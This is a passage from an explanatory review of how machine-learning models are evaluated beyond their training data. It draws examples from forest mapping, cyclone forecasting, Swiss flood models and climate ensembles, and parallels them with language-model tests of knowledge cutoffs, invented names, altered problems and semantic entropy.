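The model did barely better than predicting the average when whole clusters were left out. Ploton and colleagues then tested it on single squares after removing all training squares within a certain distance. R² was about 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 kilometres away, and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres.

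They also fitted a model that used only each square's coordinates, and it did about as well as the one that used satellite images and climate data. The images and climate data could also be used to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. The original model had apparently learned to identify a square's location and repeat nearby values. That works for filling small gaps in a map, but it is useless in a forest that nobody has surveyed.

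### How far away should the test cases be?

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that leaving out whole regions makes a model look worse than it is. Most squares on a map may be fairly close to a measured site, so a test that uses only distant squares doesn't represent them. Leaving out regions also removes whole types of environment from the training data, so the model has to extrapolate more in the test than it will in use.

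To check this, they treated an existing map of forest in the Amazon as the truth, so they knew the right value for every square. They repeatedly drew 500 training squares, fitted a random forest, and compared its true error over the whole map with the estimates from different kinds of cross-validation. Random folds estimated the error almost correctly when the training squares were evenly or randomly spread, but underestimated it when the squares were clustered. The spatial methods overestimated the error in every case.

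Wadoux and colleagues recommend collecting a new random sample of measurements from the whole mapped area. Near and distant squares then appear in the test in the right proportions, whether or not neighbours resemble each other. This is the best method if someone can pay for it and reach the sites, which is often impossible in central Africa or the Amazon.

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, accept much of the criticism but argue that a suitable choice of folds can fix the problem. Suppose the surveyed sites are in clusters, with about 5 kilometres between neighbours, and a typical square on the map is 60 kilometres from the nearest site. Random folds test the model at 5 kilometres, and leaving out whole clusters might test it at 200. Neither resembles the real task. Their method therefore works as follows:

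1. Measure the distance from each square of the map to its nearest surveyed site.
2. Group the sites into folds in many different ways, from a few large clusters to almost random folds.
3. For each grouping, measure the distance from each test site to its nearest training site.
4. Choose the grouping whose distances best match those from step 1.

In simulations with an artificial response for Spain and Portugal, this gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five patterns of sites, from regular to strongly clustered. Estimates were more accurate when the distances matched more closely. But only geographic distances are matched, so the test sites may be less unusual in climate or terrain than the squares on the map.

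Part of the dispute is about how the accuracy estimate will be used. Ploton and colleagues' low R² is relevant to someone who wants to know about a forest 100 kilometres from any survey, while Wadoux's argument applies to a government that wants the average error of a well-sampled national map. A similar mismatch can easily arise with language models. An error rate from quiz questions about well-documented subjects, like most of those that Kandpal and colleagues used, would be far too low for questions about small river gauges.

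### Withholding the strongest cyclones

Rainfall-runoff models have equations for soil and groundwater, which may help when the weather is unfamiliar. Behfar, Booij and Nourani compared two such models with two AI models. Both kinds could reproduce the response to rain, but the models with soil equations did better in the differential test.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran what is probably the clearest test of extrapolation in an AI weather model. They used FourCastNet, which learns from a reconstruction of past global weather and predicts the next state of the atmosphere in steps of a few hours. They trained it on the weather of 1979 to 2015 in several versions:

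- one with the full record
- one without the roughly 25% of samples that contained strong tropical cyclones (Category 3 to 5)
- one with the same number of samples removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept
- two with the strong cyclones removed from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific

The version with random removals controls for the possibility that a model might do worse simply because it has less data. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

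A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower, and in these data Category 5 begins at about 970 hectopascals. With strong cyclones in the training data, almost all the forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 fell below 970, though about a day late. Without them, every forecast had the storm weaken at first and then stay above 980, a moderate Category 3 storm. Nothing in the output indicated a problem. The results for other storms were similar, with the model predicting that a storm would weaken if it was already stronger at the start of the forecast than any tropical cyclone in the training data.

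The model trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so it would have passed a general test of accuracy. Removing a random quarter of the data did no noticeable harm, which means the model's failure came from the missing storms, not the smaller amount of data.

The model had seen such low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. A check against the global pressure range would therefore have placed Hurricane Lee within the range of the training data. But storms outside the tropics get their energy differently and have a different relationship between wind and pressure, so they were little help. Strong cyclones in another tropical ocean were much more useful. Each of the two versions trained without strong storms in one ocean still predicted many of them there. For three of the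 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on the full record.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast winds and pressures obeyed a basic physical balance that holds in real cyclones. Both versions, including the one with the full record, broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, so it doesn't explain why only one of them missed the storms.

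They expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way but tested only one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones improved forecasts in several respects. However, it did not retrain the models without strong storms, so it is still unknown whether they can extrapolate to storms stronger than any in their training data.

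### Questions from after the knowledge cutoff

For a language model, the easiest period to withhold is the one after its knowledge cutoff. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) used a program to write true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from each day's news, and tested a range of models on them. Between January 2020 and December 2024, average accuracy fell from about 65% to 51% on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would get 50%, and from about 58% to 52% on the multiple-choice questions. Letting the models search older news articles helped, but accuracy still declined.

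Nobody can derive the winner of an election from text written the year before, so a model's failure to name the winner doesn't indicate a defect, but complete confidence in any answer would. A maths problem written after the model was trained is a fairer test, because the model can solve it with rules it has already learned.

Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly a thousand new maths problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, matching a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised leaked questions from the old set. Even so, most of their skill carried over to the new problems, and the strongest models showed little or no drop.

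A model's official cutoff doesn't reliably show how recent its knowledge is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models' predictions which version of a changing text, such as a Wikipedia article, each model knew best. That version was often much older than the official cutoff implied. Recent collections of web pages contain many old copies of such texts, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly. A model with a 2023 cutoff may therefore give a town's 2019 population. Asking only about events after the official cutoff would miss this problem.

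*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several other leaks in tests of forecasting. If the model may search the web, a date filter can let through an old page that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects only questions that already have a definite answer, and one of them is "Will this dam fail before 2030?" The answer must be yes, because if the dam had not yet failed, the question would still be open.

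### Models that stop at a chosen year

A more controlled approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen year and then ask it about what came later. The tester already knows the answers and doesn't have to wait for new events.

He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025) did this for finance in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They trained a series of models, each only on text available by a given date, and used them to predict the next day's share prices from news. After adjusting for risk, an investor following these predictions would have done about as well as one following a much larger Llama model whose training text included later years. Hindsight seems to have helped little here. It could help far more with a question such as which bank will fail, where the answer is a single well-known event.

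Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went back further with *talkie*, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. In one test, they put a few example programs in the prompt and had it write new ones in Python, a language that appeared 60 years later. It did far worse than a model trained on the modern web. Most of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a very small step, but it's a valid inference that the training text can't have contained.

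Keeping later knowledge out was difficult. An earlier version of the model knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, both of which came after 1930. Scanned books can carry the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction to an old text. A hydrologist can see which years of a river record are in the fitting data, but one wrongly dated book is easy to miss among billions of words, and it may contain the fact being tested.

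Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of the same type, which *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 in "'It's Soon'". Testers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. They would have to decide what counts as success, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and predicted that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. They would also have to word the request without giving hints, because a physicist who knows the answer could easily steer the model towards it.

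### Leaving out facts and skills

Sun and colleagues removed one kind of storm from the training data and kept everything else. Kandpal and colleagues did much the same with a language model, retraining it without the documents that matched certain quiz questions.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining data. The models knew much less about that subject, but their unrelated abilities didn't measurably suffer. As with FourCastNet, a general test would not have revealed the gap. The models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, so a test without retrieval may be a poor predictor of how a chatbot that can search the web will perform.

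Withholding a fact from training data is much harder than withholding a storm. If the record contains no storm above 60 millimetres, the model hasn't been trained on one, but a fact can remain in a paraphrase, a translation or a table after the obvious sentences are removed. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions that the usual searches for matching text did not detect. Its scores on those tests rose to about the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model.

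Other facts can also imply the missing one. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) further trained a model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example stated this. This didn't always work, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns. When it does work, the training data support the answer, but someone who searched the new examples for the name "Paris" would wrongly record it as a guess.

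The computing needed to retrain models limits all of these tests. Coron and colleagues could refit their models thousands of times because each had only a handful of parameters. Sun and colleagues explain in an article about their work that experiments like theirs are uncommon even for AI weather models, because training takes so much computing and those who have it would rather use it to improve forecasts. Nobody is likely to retrain a leading chatbot dozens of times to see what it does without certain books. Experiments on smaller models are feasible, but a larger model might infer a withheld fact that a small one misses, or memorise one that leaked into the training data.

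An option that takes less work is closer to Nicolle and colleagues' single-run check. The tester asks one finished model many questions with known answers and looks at how the errors change with the date of the event or the obscurity of the subject. For example, a river agency could ask a chatbot for the record flow at 200 gauges whose figures it has on file. If the chatbot gets 140 right, 70% is a fair estimate of its accuracy for similar gauges, provided the agency chose the 200 at random and their figures were no easier to find online than those for the other gauges. The estimate is much less useful for judging the chatbot's answer for one particular gauge, because it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

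## Tests on invented conditions

A withheld-data test needs a measured answer, which may not exist for the conditions that worry people most. Few rivers have records long enough to include a flood that happens once in 300 years. In a stress test, the modeller makes up plausible inputs that nobody has observed, such as a storm heavier than any on record, and runs the finished model on them. There is no measured flow to compare the result with, so the modeller checks it against known laws or a reference model that people have reason to trust.

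In the valley whose soil takes up 40 millimetres, 33% of the rain from a 60-millimetre storm reaches the river, compared with 56% from a 90-millimetre storm. Real valleys are less simple, but hydrologists generally expect this share to rise, or at least not to fall, as a storm gets heavier and more of the ground fills with water. If a model predicts that the share will fall, the model is probably wrong, even though nobody knows the right flow.

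### Design storms on Swiss rivers

Engineers who build dams and bridges use invented storms. They estimate from rainfall records how much rain has, for example, a 1-in-300 chance of falling at a place in any one year, and they call this a design storm. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) fed design storms to a neural network that predicts river flow.

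They trained the network on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. For the stress test, they chose 25 catchments with a weather station inside or nearby. They found 201 days of heavy rain in a later period and replaced the real rain with storms lasting one, three or five days. The storms had return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. For comparison, they ran the same storms through a hybrid model, in which a similar network only sets the parameters of a conventional rainfall-runoff model. The conventional part tracks the water, so rain can't disappear from it.

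Hydrologists often express flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment. On this scale, the highest flow in the training data was 183 millimetres a day, from a flood in central Switzerland in August 2005. Yet the network could not predict more than 73 millimetres a day, whatever the input. Its highest prediction in the tests was 60, in response to 304 millimetres of rain in one day. The prediction didn't go above 60 even when Baste and colleagues tried an unrealistic 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days.

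The problem was clearest in the three catchments with the highest flows. From the 50-year to the 300-year storm, the rain increased by 39% but the network's predicted flow increased by only 6%, so the predicted share of rain reaching the river fell by roughly a quarter. The hybrid's predicted flow increased by 51%. Across the largest events in all 25 catchments, the rain increased by 43%, the network's predicted flow by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%.

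The network did better than the hybrid on ordinary test data, with a median efficiency of 0.84 against 0.79. When it received the real rain, its errors on the 201 heavy-rain days were also slightly smaller. A test on withheld data, even one limited to those days, would therefore have favoured the network, even though it fails on the largest storms.

### How the network blocks the rain

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a type that hydrologists now use widely. It works through a year of weather day by day and carries a set of memory cells forward, in this case 64. Each day, it updates every cell in two steps:

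new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new signal

cell output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the day's weather and its own previous outputs. If the input gate is 0.1, only a tenth of the day's signal enters the memory. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so doubling a cell's memory from 2 to 4 raises its tanh only from 0.96 to just under 1.

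The predicted flow is a constant plus a weighted sum of the 64 cell outputs. Each output is between −1 and 1, so the flow can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, however much rain falls. The limit of 73 is the average of this maximum over five networks that Baste and colleagues trained from different random starting values.

In the one-day storms, at most about 50% to 75% of the cells came close to their limits, and this share hardly changed as the rain increased. Baste and colleagues found that most of these storms never reached the memory, because the input gate kept the new signal out or the forget gate discarded much of what the cells already held. Longer storms had more time to reach the memory, and the network's predictions were closer to the hybrid's for three-day storms and closer still for five-day storms, which also brought less rain per day.

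Larger networks and more data helped, but only partly:

| Network | Calculated limit (mm a day) | Highest flow in the storm tests | Highest flow in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Flows above 73 occurred on only 66 days in the Swiss training data, about 0.01% of the total, so getting them wrong added little to the network's training error. Baste and colleagues suspect that this rarity, the way training scores errors, and noise in the measurements contributed to the limit, but they couldn't separate these causes. Giving the largest errors more weight raised the calculated limit to about 101 without a matching rise in the flows the network predicted, and it made ordinary predictions worse.

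A distance check on the inputs would miss part of this problem. It can flag 304 millimetres of rain, because the heaviest day in the training data had 234. But it would not flag the 66 days of high flow, because they were training cases.

The experiment has weaknesses. Baste and colleagues changed only the rain, not temperature or sunshine, so some of the odd behaviour could come from an unnatural combination of inputs. They tried to limit this by altering only days that were already very wet. They also used rainfall measured at single stations, although the network was trained on averages over catchments. More realistic invented storms may become available. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a storm generator whose developers withheld 96 extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training. The generator produced storms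 as long and intense as many of those withheld.

The hybrid, which serves as the reference model, may also underestimate the largest floods, though by less. The flow it predicts rises almost in proportion to the rain, while the flow from a filling valley should rise faster.

### An earlier study that favoured the network

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, had reached a much more favourable conclusion about LSTMs from a withheld-data test on 498 US catchments. They trained the models only on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less, and tested them on years with larger floods.

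| Model | Median efficiency | Typical bias in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| LSTM that must conserve water | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model (conventional) | 0.66 | −31% |
| US National Water Model (conventional) | 0.67 | −20% |

All four models underpredicted high flows, but the ordinary LSTM was the least biased. It also had the smallest average error in the size of flood peaks, except for floods with return periods between 25 and 100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. That model had an advantage because its developers had not excluded large floods when they fitted it. Frame and colleagues were surprised that forcing the network to conserve water made it worse.

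The two studies measured different things. Frame and colleagues tested which model most closely matched real floods. A network can be the closest match and still respond too weakly to extra rain, especially if the other models have different faults. Baste and colleagues examined the shape of the response, focusing on the events with the highest flows, where the limit matters most.

The withheld floods were also less unfamiliar to the network than they might seem. Frame and colleagues set the five-year threshold separately for each river but trained one network on all the rivers together. A flood that is unprecedented on a small dry river may be routine, in millimetres a day, on a wet river whose data the network learned from. By contrast, some of the Swiss design storms exceeded the heaviest rain in any of the training catchments. Baste and colleagues add that nobody who wanted good flood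 forecasts would deliberately leave known floods out of the training data.

Newer results on real floods are consistent with both studies. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* reports that hybrids performed much like LSTMs in most cases, but had slightly lower errors and predicted higher peaks in the most extreme ones. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) compared hourly models on US rivers in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*. Their hybrid had about the same median efficiency as an LSTM (0.71 versus 0.73). But for floods with return periods of 100 years or more, the LSTM's typical error in peak size was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The two models used different weather data, which could account for some of the gap.

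### Warming the oceans

Climate modellers can stress-test a model by raising the temperature of the whole sea surface by a few degrees and seeing how the simulated atmosphere responds. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare eight AI climate models from six groups.

The developers were to train their models on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 from observed sea temperatures and sea ice, so the years 2015 to 2024 were withheld from training. In further runs, the oceans were 2 or 4 degrees warmer than observed. Physics-based models predict that the air over the sea then warms about as much as the water, and the air over land warms more.

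| AI models | Warming in the withheld decade | Response to warmer oceans |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | fairly accurate | close to the physics-based model |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | fairly accurate | general warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | too weak | too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The eighth model is a second version of NeuralGCM that shares its core. Most of these models matched the weather reconstruction's average conditions since 1979 more closely than the conventional model in the comparison did, but they had also been trained on that reconstruction. Three of them simulated cooler continents when the oceans warmed, which their results for the period since 1979 gave little reason to expect.

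The withheld decade gave some warning, since the same three models had also warmed too little then. But it didn't reveal the missing land warming in the two ArchesWeather models. DLESyM's good result in that decade slightly overstates its skill, because its training data ran to the middle of 2016.

The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide concentration as an input. It rose steadily throughout the training period, so a model can use it to identify the year and learn when each large El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) happened. The forest model that Ploton and colleagues tested used location as a similar shortcut.

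An earlier version of ACE2.1 that received carbon dioxide as an input reproduced the warming trend. The new version does not, and Henn and colleagues think the removal of carbon dioxide is the likely reason. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026) that a climate model needs causes such as greenhouse gases as explicit inputs, so that users can vary them independently. A model that receives only sea temperatures can't show what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled before the sea had time to warm. But carbon dioxide and sea temperatures rose together in the historical record, so simply adding carbon dioxide to the inputs wouldn't teach a model to separate their effects.

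### Asking about things that don't exist

A made-up name is an easy invented condition for testing a language model. Unlike with a design storm, the tester knows the right response, which is that no such thing seems to exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 such names, including "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", "pericline circuit" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the names they checked might exist, but removing those didn't change the findings.

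The wording of a question makes a large difference. The table shows how often five of the 23 models treated invented technical terms as real or answered when they should have declined.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
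| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

Asking whether something exists before asking about it is therefore an easy check, though it doesn't always work. The newest model in the table did worse than its predecessor on three of the four questions. The small Llama model looks best, but it also declined relatively often when the researchers asked about common, real things.

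The figures for meaning probably overstate the problem. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a doctor could sensibly guess what it would mean. Under Jung and Gonen's rule, a model that confidently gave that meaning would be hallucinating. A date could not be guessed from the term in this way.

Models that declined more often to answer about invented names also tended to decline more often about rare real ones (correlation 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common ones). Invented names may therefore help predict how a model handles obscure subjects. They can't show how often its answers about those subjects are wrong, because an answer about a rare real thing can be right.

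A river agency testing a chatbot on 200 real gauges could add 20 invented ones. If the chatbot gave a record flow for most of the invented gauges, its figures for obscure real gauges would deserve much less trust. The agency should run this test on the version its staff use, since Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chatbots decline to answer, presumably because a search for an invented name finds nothing.

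Performance varies a lot between products. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model answered 69% of 110 questions with a false premise as if the premise were true, compared with about 26% for the closest comparable model. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions.

### Familiar problems with new rules

A tester can also alter a well-known problem so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. In the valley with 40 millimetres of soil storage, for example, a 60-millimetre storm leaves 20 millimetres to run off. The tester could ask how much a 35-millimetre storm leaves. The correct answer is zero, because the soil absorbs all the rain, but a model that scales runoff with rainfall would give about 12 millimetres.

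The right response depends on the kind of change, and some kinds are easier to check than others:

| Change | Right response | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| New names, wording or layout | the same answer | the original answer key |
| New numbers | a new answer | repeat the calculation |
| New rule | often a new answer | solve the altered problem |
| A contradiction, or a missing fact | "this has no answer" | a proof or an expert |

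*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the first and last kinds. It includes a reworded problem only if the numbers and the answer stay the same, and an unanswerable one only after a check confirms that it can't be answered. Without such checks, a supposed failure may be the tester's mistake.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed the conditions of famous riddles and logic puzzles, often making the solution trivial. More often than not, the models still used the reasoning that fits the original puzzle. This resembles their mistake about walking to the car wash.

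Leading models still make some of these mistakes. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) altered olympiad-style maths problems by rewording them, renaming the variables, moving them to a different setting or making them unsolvable, and gives examples in which frontier models lost accuracy. Because these examples were selected, they show that the failures occur but not how common they are.

When the supplied data don't settle the answer, a tester can sometimes still work out how uncertain a good answer should be. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. They then calculated many curves of the same type that pass through those points. Where these curves are far apart, a model should be less certain. With a neutral prompt, the models' uncertainty often had little to do with that spread, or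 even fell as the spread grew. A warning that the points didn't determine the curve improved the match, at least when the researchers asked about one position at a time.

But telling the models the wrong type of curve made their predictions less accurate. The study included older models such as GPT-4o and had them answer without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do better.

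### Very small changes

At the other extreme from a 300-year storm is a change too small to matter. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) tests this on 1,347 German catchments. For each day's rain, temperature and potential evaporation, the researchers worked out which direction of change would increase the model's error, and moved the value a small step that way:

new input = old input + ε × sign(slope of the error)

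Here ε is the step size, and the sign is +1 or −1. Large failures were rare, and the LSTMs were generally more robust than a conventional model. This doesn't contradict the Swiss results, because a model whose output has stopped responding to rain would easily pass a test that makes small changes to the rain.

The language-model version is a typo or a rewording that leaves the meaning intact. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites an early study in which trivial changes to a prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects, though it used different models and tests. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

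| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, split or missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before or after the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas or emotional phrases | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. But letting Claude reason step by step on questions with the most harmful word-level changes reduced its average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions tidier and therefore easier. People's own rewordings could be harder.

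A small average drop can hide many unstable answers. Suppose each paraphrase has a 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, independently of the others. With five paraphrases, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses this stricter count and reports that many correct answers became wrong under at least one of several equivalent wordings, even with larger models. However, the count includes only questions the model first answered correctly, so it leaves out wrong answers that become right. Any lucky guesses among the correct answers will also tend to go wrong on a second try.

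### What replaces a conservation law in history or law

A hydrologist can use conservation of mass to rule out some answers, such as a flood with more water than the rain, snow and ground could supply, but that law alone can't determine the flow. History and law have similar rules, although they usually rule out less.

The order of events is one of them. A person can't sign a treaty after dying, and a court can't rely on a judgment that another court hasn't given yet. Logic is another. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a question about the name of a married bachelor's wife, which a reader can reject without looking anything up. It also has questions whose premise conflicts with a supplied text. One asks where Jane Smith is buried, though the text says she is alive and lives in London. Another asks how many cars of a certain model a company sold, though the company never released that model.

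With some legal questions, as with a maths problem, a tester can change the facts and still know the correct answer. Suppose a statute gives people six years to sue, with no exceptions. If the tester moves the date of the claim from five years after the harm to seven, the correct answer changes from "in time" to "too late". But if the case depends on whether a driver took reasonable care, and the tester changes what the driver glanced at from a phone to a map, good lawyers may disagree about the result. The best reference is then a panel of experts, much like the one that judged whether the Rhine delta model responded plausibly to altered dikes.

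These checks can show that an answer is wrong, but passing them is weak evidence that it is right. An invented treaty can have possible dates. Similarly, the network that Frame and colleagues forced to conserve water predicted the large floods less accurately than the network without that constraint.

A question about a changed past has no true answer, but the tester can still check whether the response is consistent with the change. If the question supposes that Archduke Franz Ferdinand survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, historians could disagree about whether a general war would have followed. But an answer in which Austria-Hungary still sends Serbia an ultimatum over his murder is wrong either way.

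## Agreement between repeated answers and between models

When there is no measured answer or rule to check against, a user can ask again, or ask another model, and see whether the answers agree. Climate scientists can't yet compare a forecast for 2100 with measurements, so they similarly use the spread of an ensemble, which is a set of runs or models, to judge uncertainty. But agreement is good evidence only if the members of the ensemble tend to make different mistakes.

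### What the spread of an ensemble measures

An initial-condition ensemble runs one climate model many times from slightly different starting states. Weather is chaotic, so a tiny difference in starting temperature produces quite different storms within a few weeks. The spread among the runs shows how much natural variation alone could change a result such as the average rainfall of the 2040s. If the model makes clouds too bright, it does so in every run, so the spread doesn't reveal the error.

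In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, modellers keep the equations fixed and vary the uncertain numbers in them, such as how fast ice crystals fall out of a cloud. This shows how much the forecast depends on those numbers, but not whether the equations are wrong or leave something out.

A multi-model ensemble collects models from many institutes. The best known come from successive rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, in which institutes run their models under the same conditions. The spread of results in these ensembles also reflects differences in the models' equations. But the institutes submit whatever models they have, and the spread does not reveal an error that all the models share.

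| Ensemble | What its spread reflects | What it misses | Nearest language-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | natural variation | every error of that model | one model answers the same question many times |
| Perturbed-parameter | uncertain parameters | errors in the equations | slightly altered copies of one model, for example with random parts switched off |
| Multi-model | differences between models | errors the models share | models from several companies answer the same question |

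The first counterpart is only a loose match. Differences between climate runs simulate variation in the real atmosphere, but a person's birthday is fixed, so differences between a language model's answers about it can reflect only the probabilities inside the model.

### Shared code and shared errors

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were. The groups matched much of what the researchers knew about the models' origins. Models were especially similar if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component or were successive versions of one model. In a sequel of the same name, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that most models in the next CMIP round were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some shared ideas and code with other models.

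The name of the institute that built a climate model is a poor guide to whether the model is independent of others. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) found a high correlation between an Italian and a German model, probably because both use an atmospheric component called ECHAM.

Two models can produce similar outputs because both are accurate, so similar outputs don't necessarily mean similar errors. *Covariance approximation for large multivariate spatial data sets* (2012) therefore examined the errors themselves. They were generally correlated, most strongly between models from the same group, though some pairs of models had errors with little in common.

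A standard formula gives the number of independent models that would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies the formula to families of AI models that read both images and text, and credits it to the statistician Leslie Kish. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent models. With a correlation of 0.1, the ten models would be equivalent to 5.3 independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps at a correlation of 0.5, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

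The spread also makes such an ensemble look more precise than it is. Suppose each of the ten models has an error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and that half the variance comes from a fault they all share and half from faults of their own. The forecasts differ only because of the models' own faults, so the standard deviation across forecasts is about 0.71 degrees. Someone who assumed the models were independent would calculate the standard error of their average as 0.71/√10, or 0.22 degrees. The true standard error is √(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 0.74 degrees, more than three times as large.

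*CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argues that the ensemble of that time very likely understated the real uncertainty for this reason. One remedy is to widen the spread, as *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate* (2009) did for 15 models. But it had to assume its error correlations (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), because nobody can measure a forecast's errors before the period it covers. Widening the spread also doesn't move its centre. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) assumes that the average of all possible models would equal the true future climate, and calls this assumption "perhaps somewhat optimistic".

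Epidemic forecasts can be checked against outcomes within weeks. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The ensemble's error was 34% lower than a baseline's, hardly better than the best single model, whose error was 33% lower. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the improvement would have been 97%. Most of the models were probably also somewhat biased, so correlated errors don't explain the whole gap.

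### Semantic entropy

A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can give a different answer when someone repeats the question. Comparing the answers is harder than comparing temperatures, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this in three steps:

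1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model or a smaller specialised program judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

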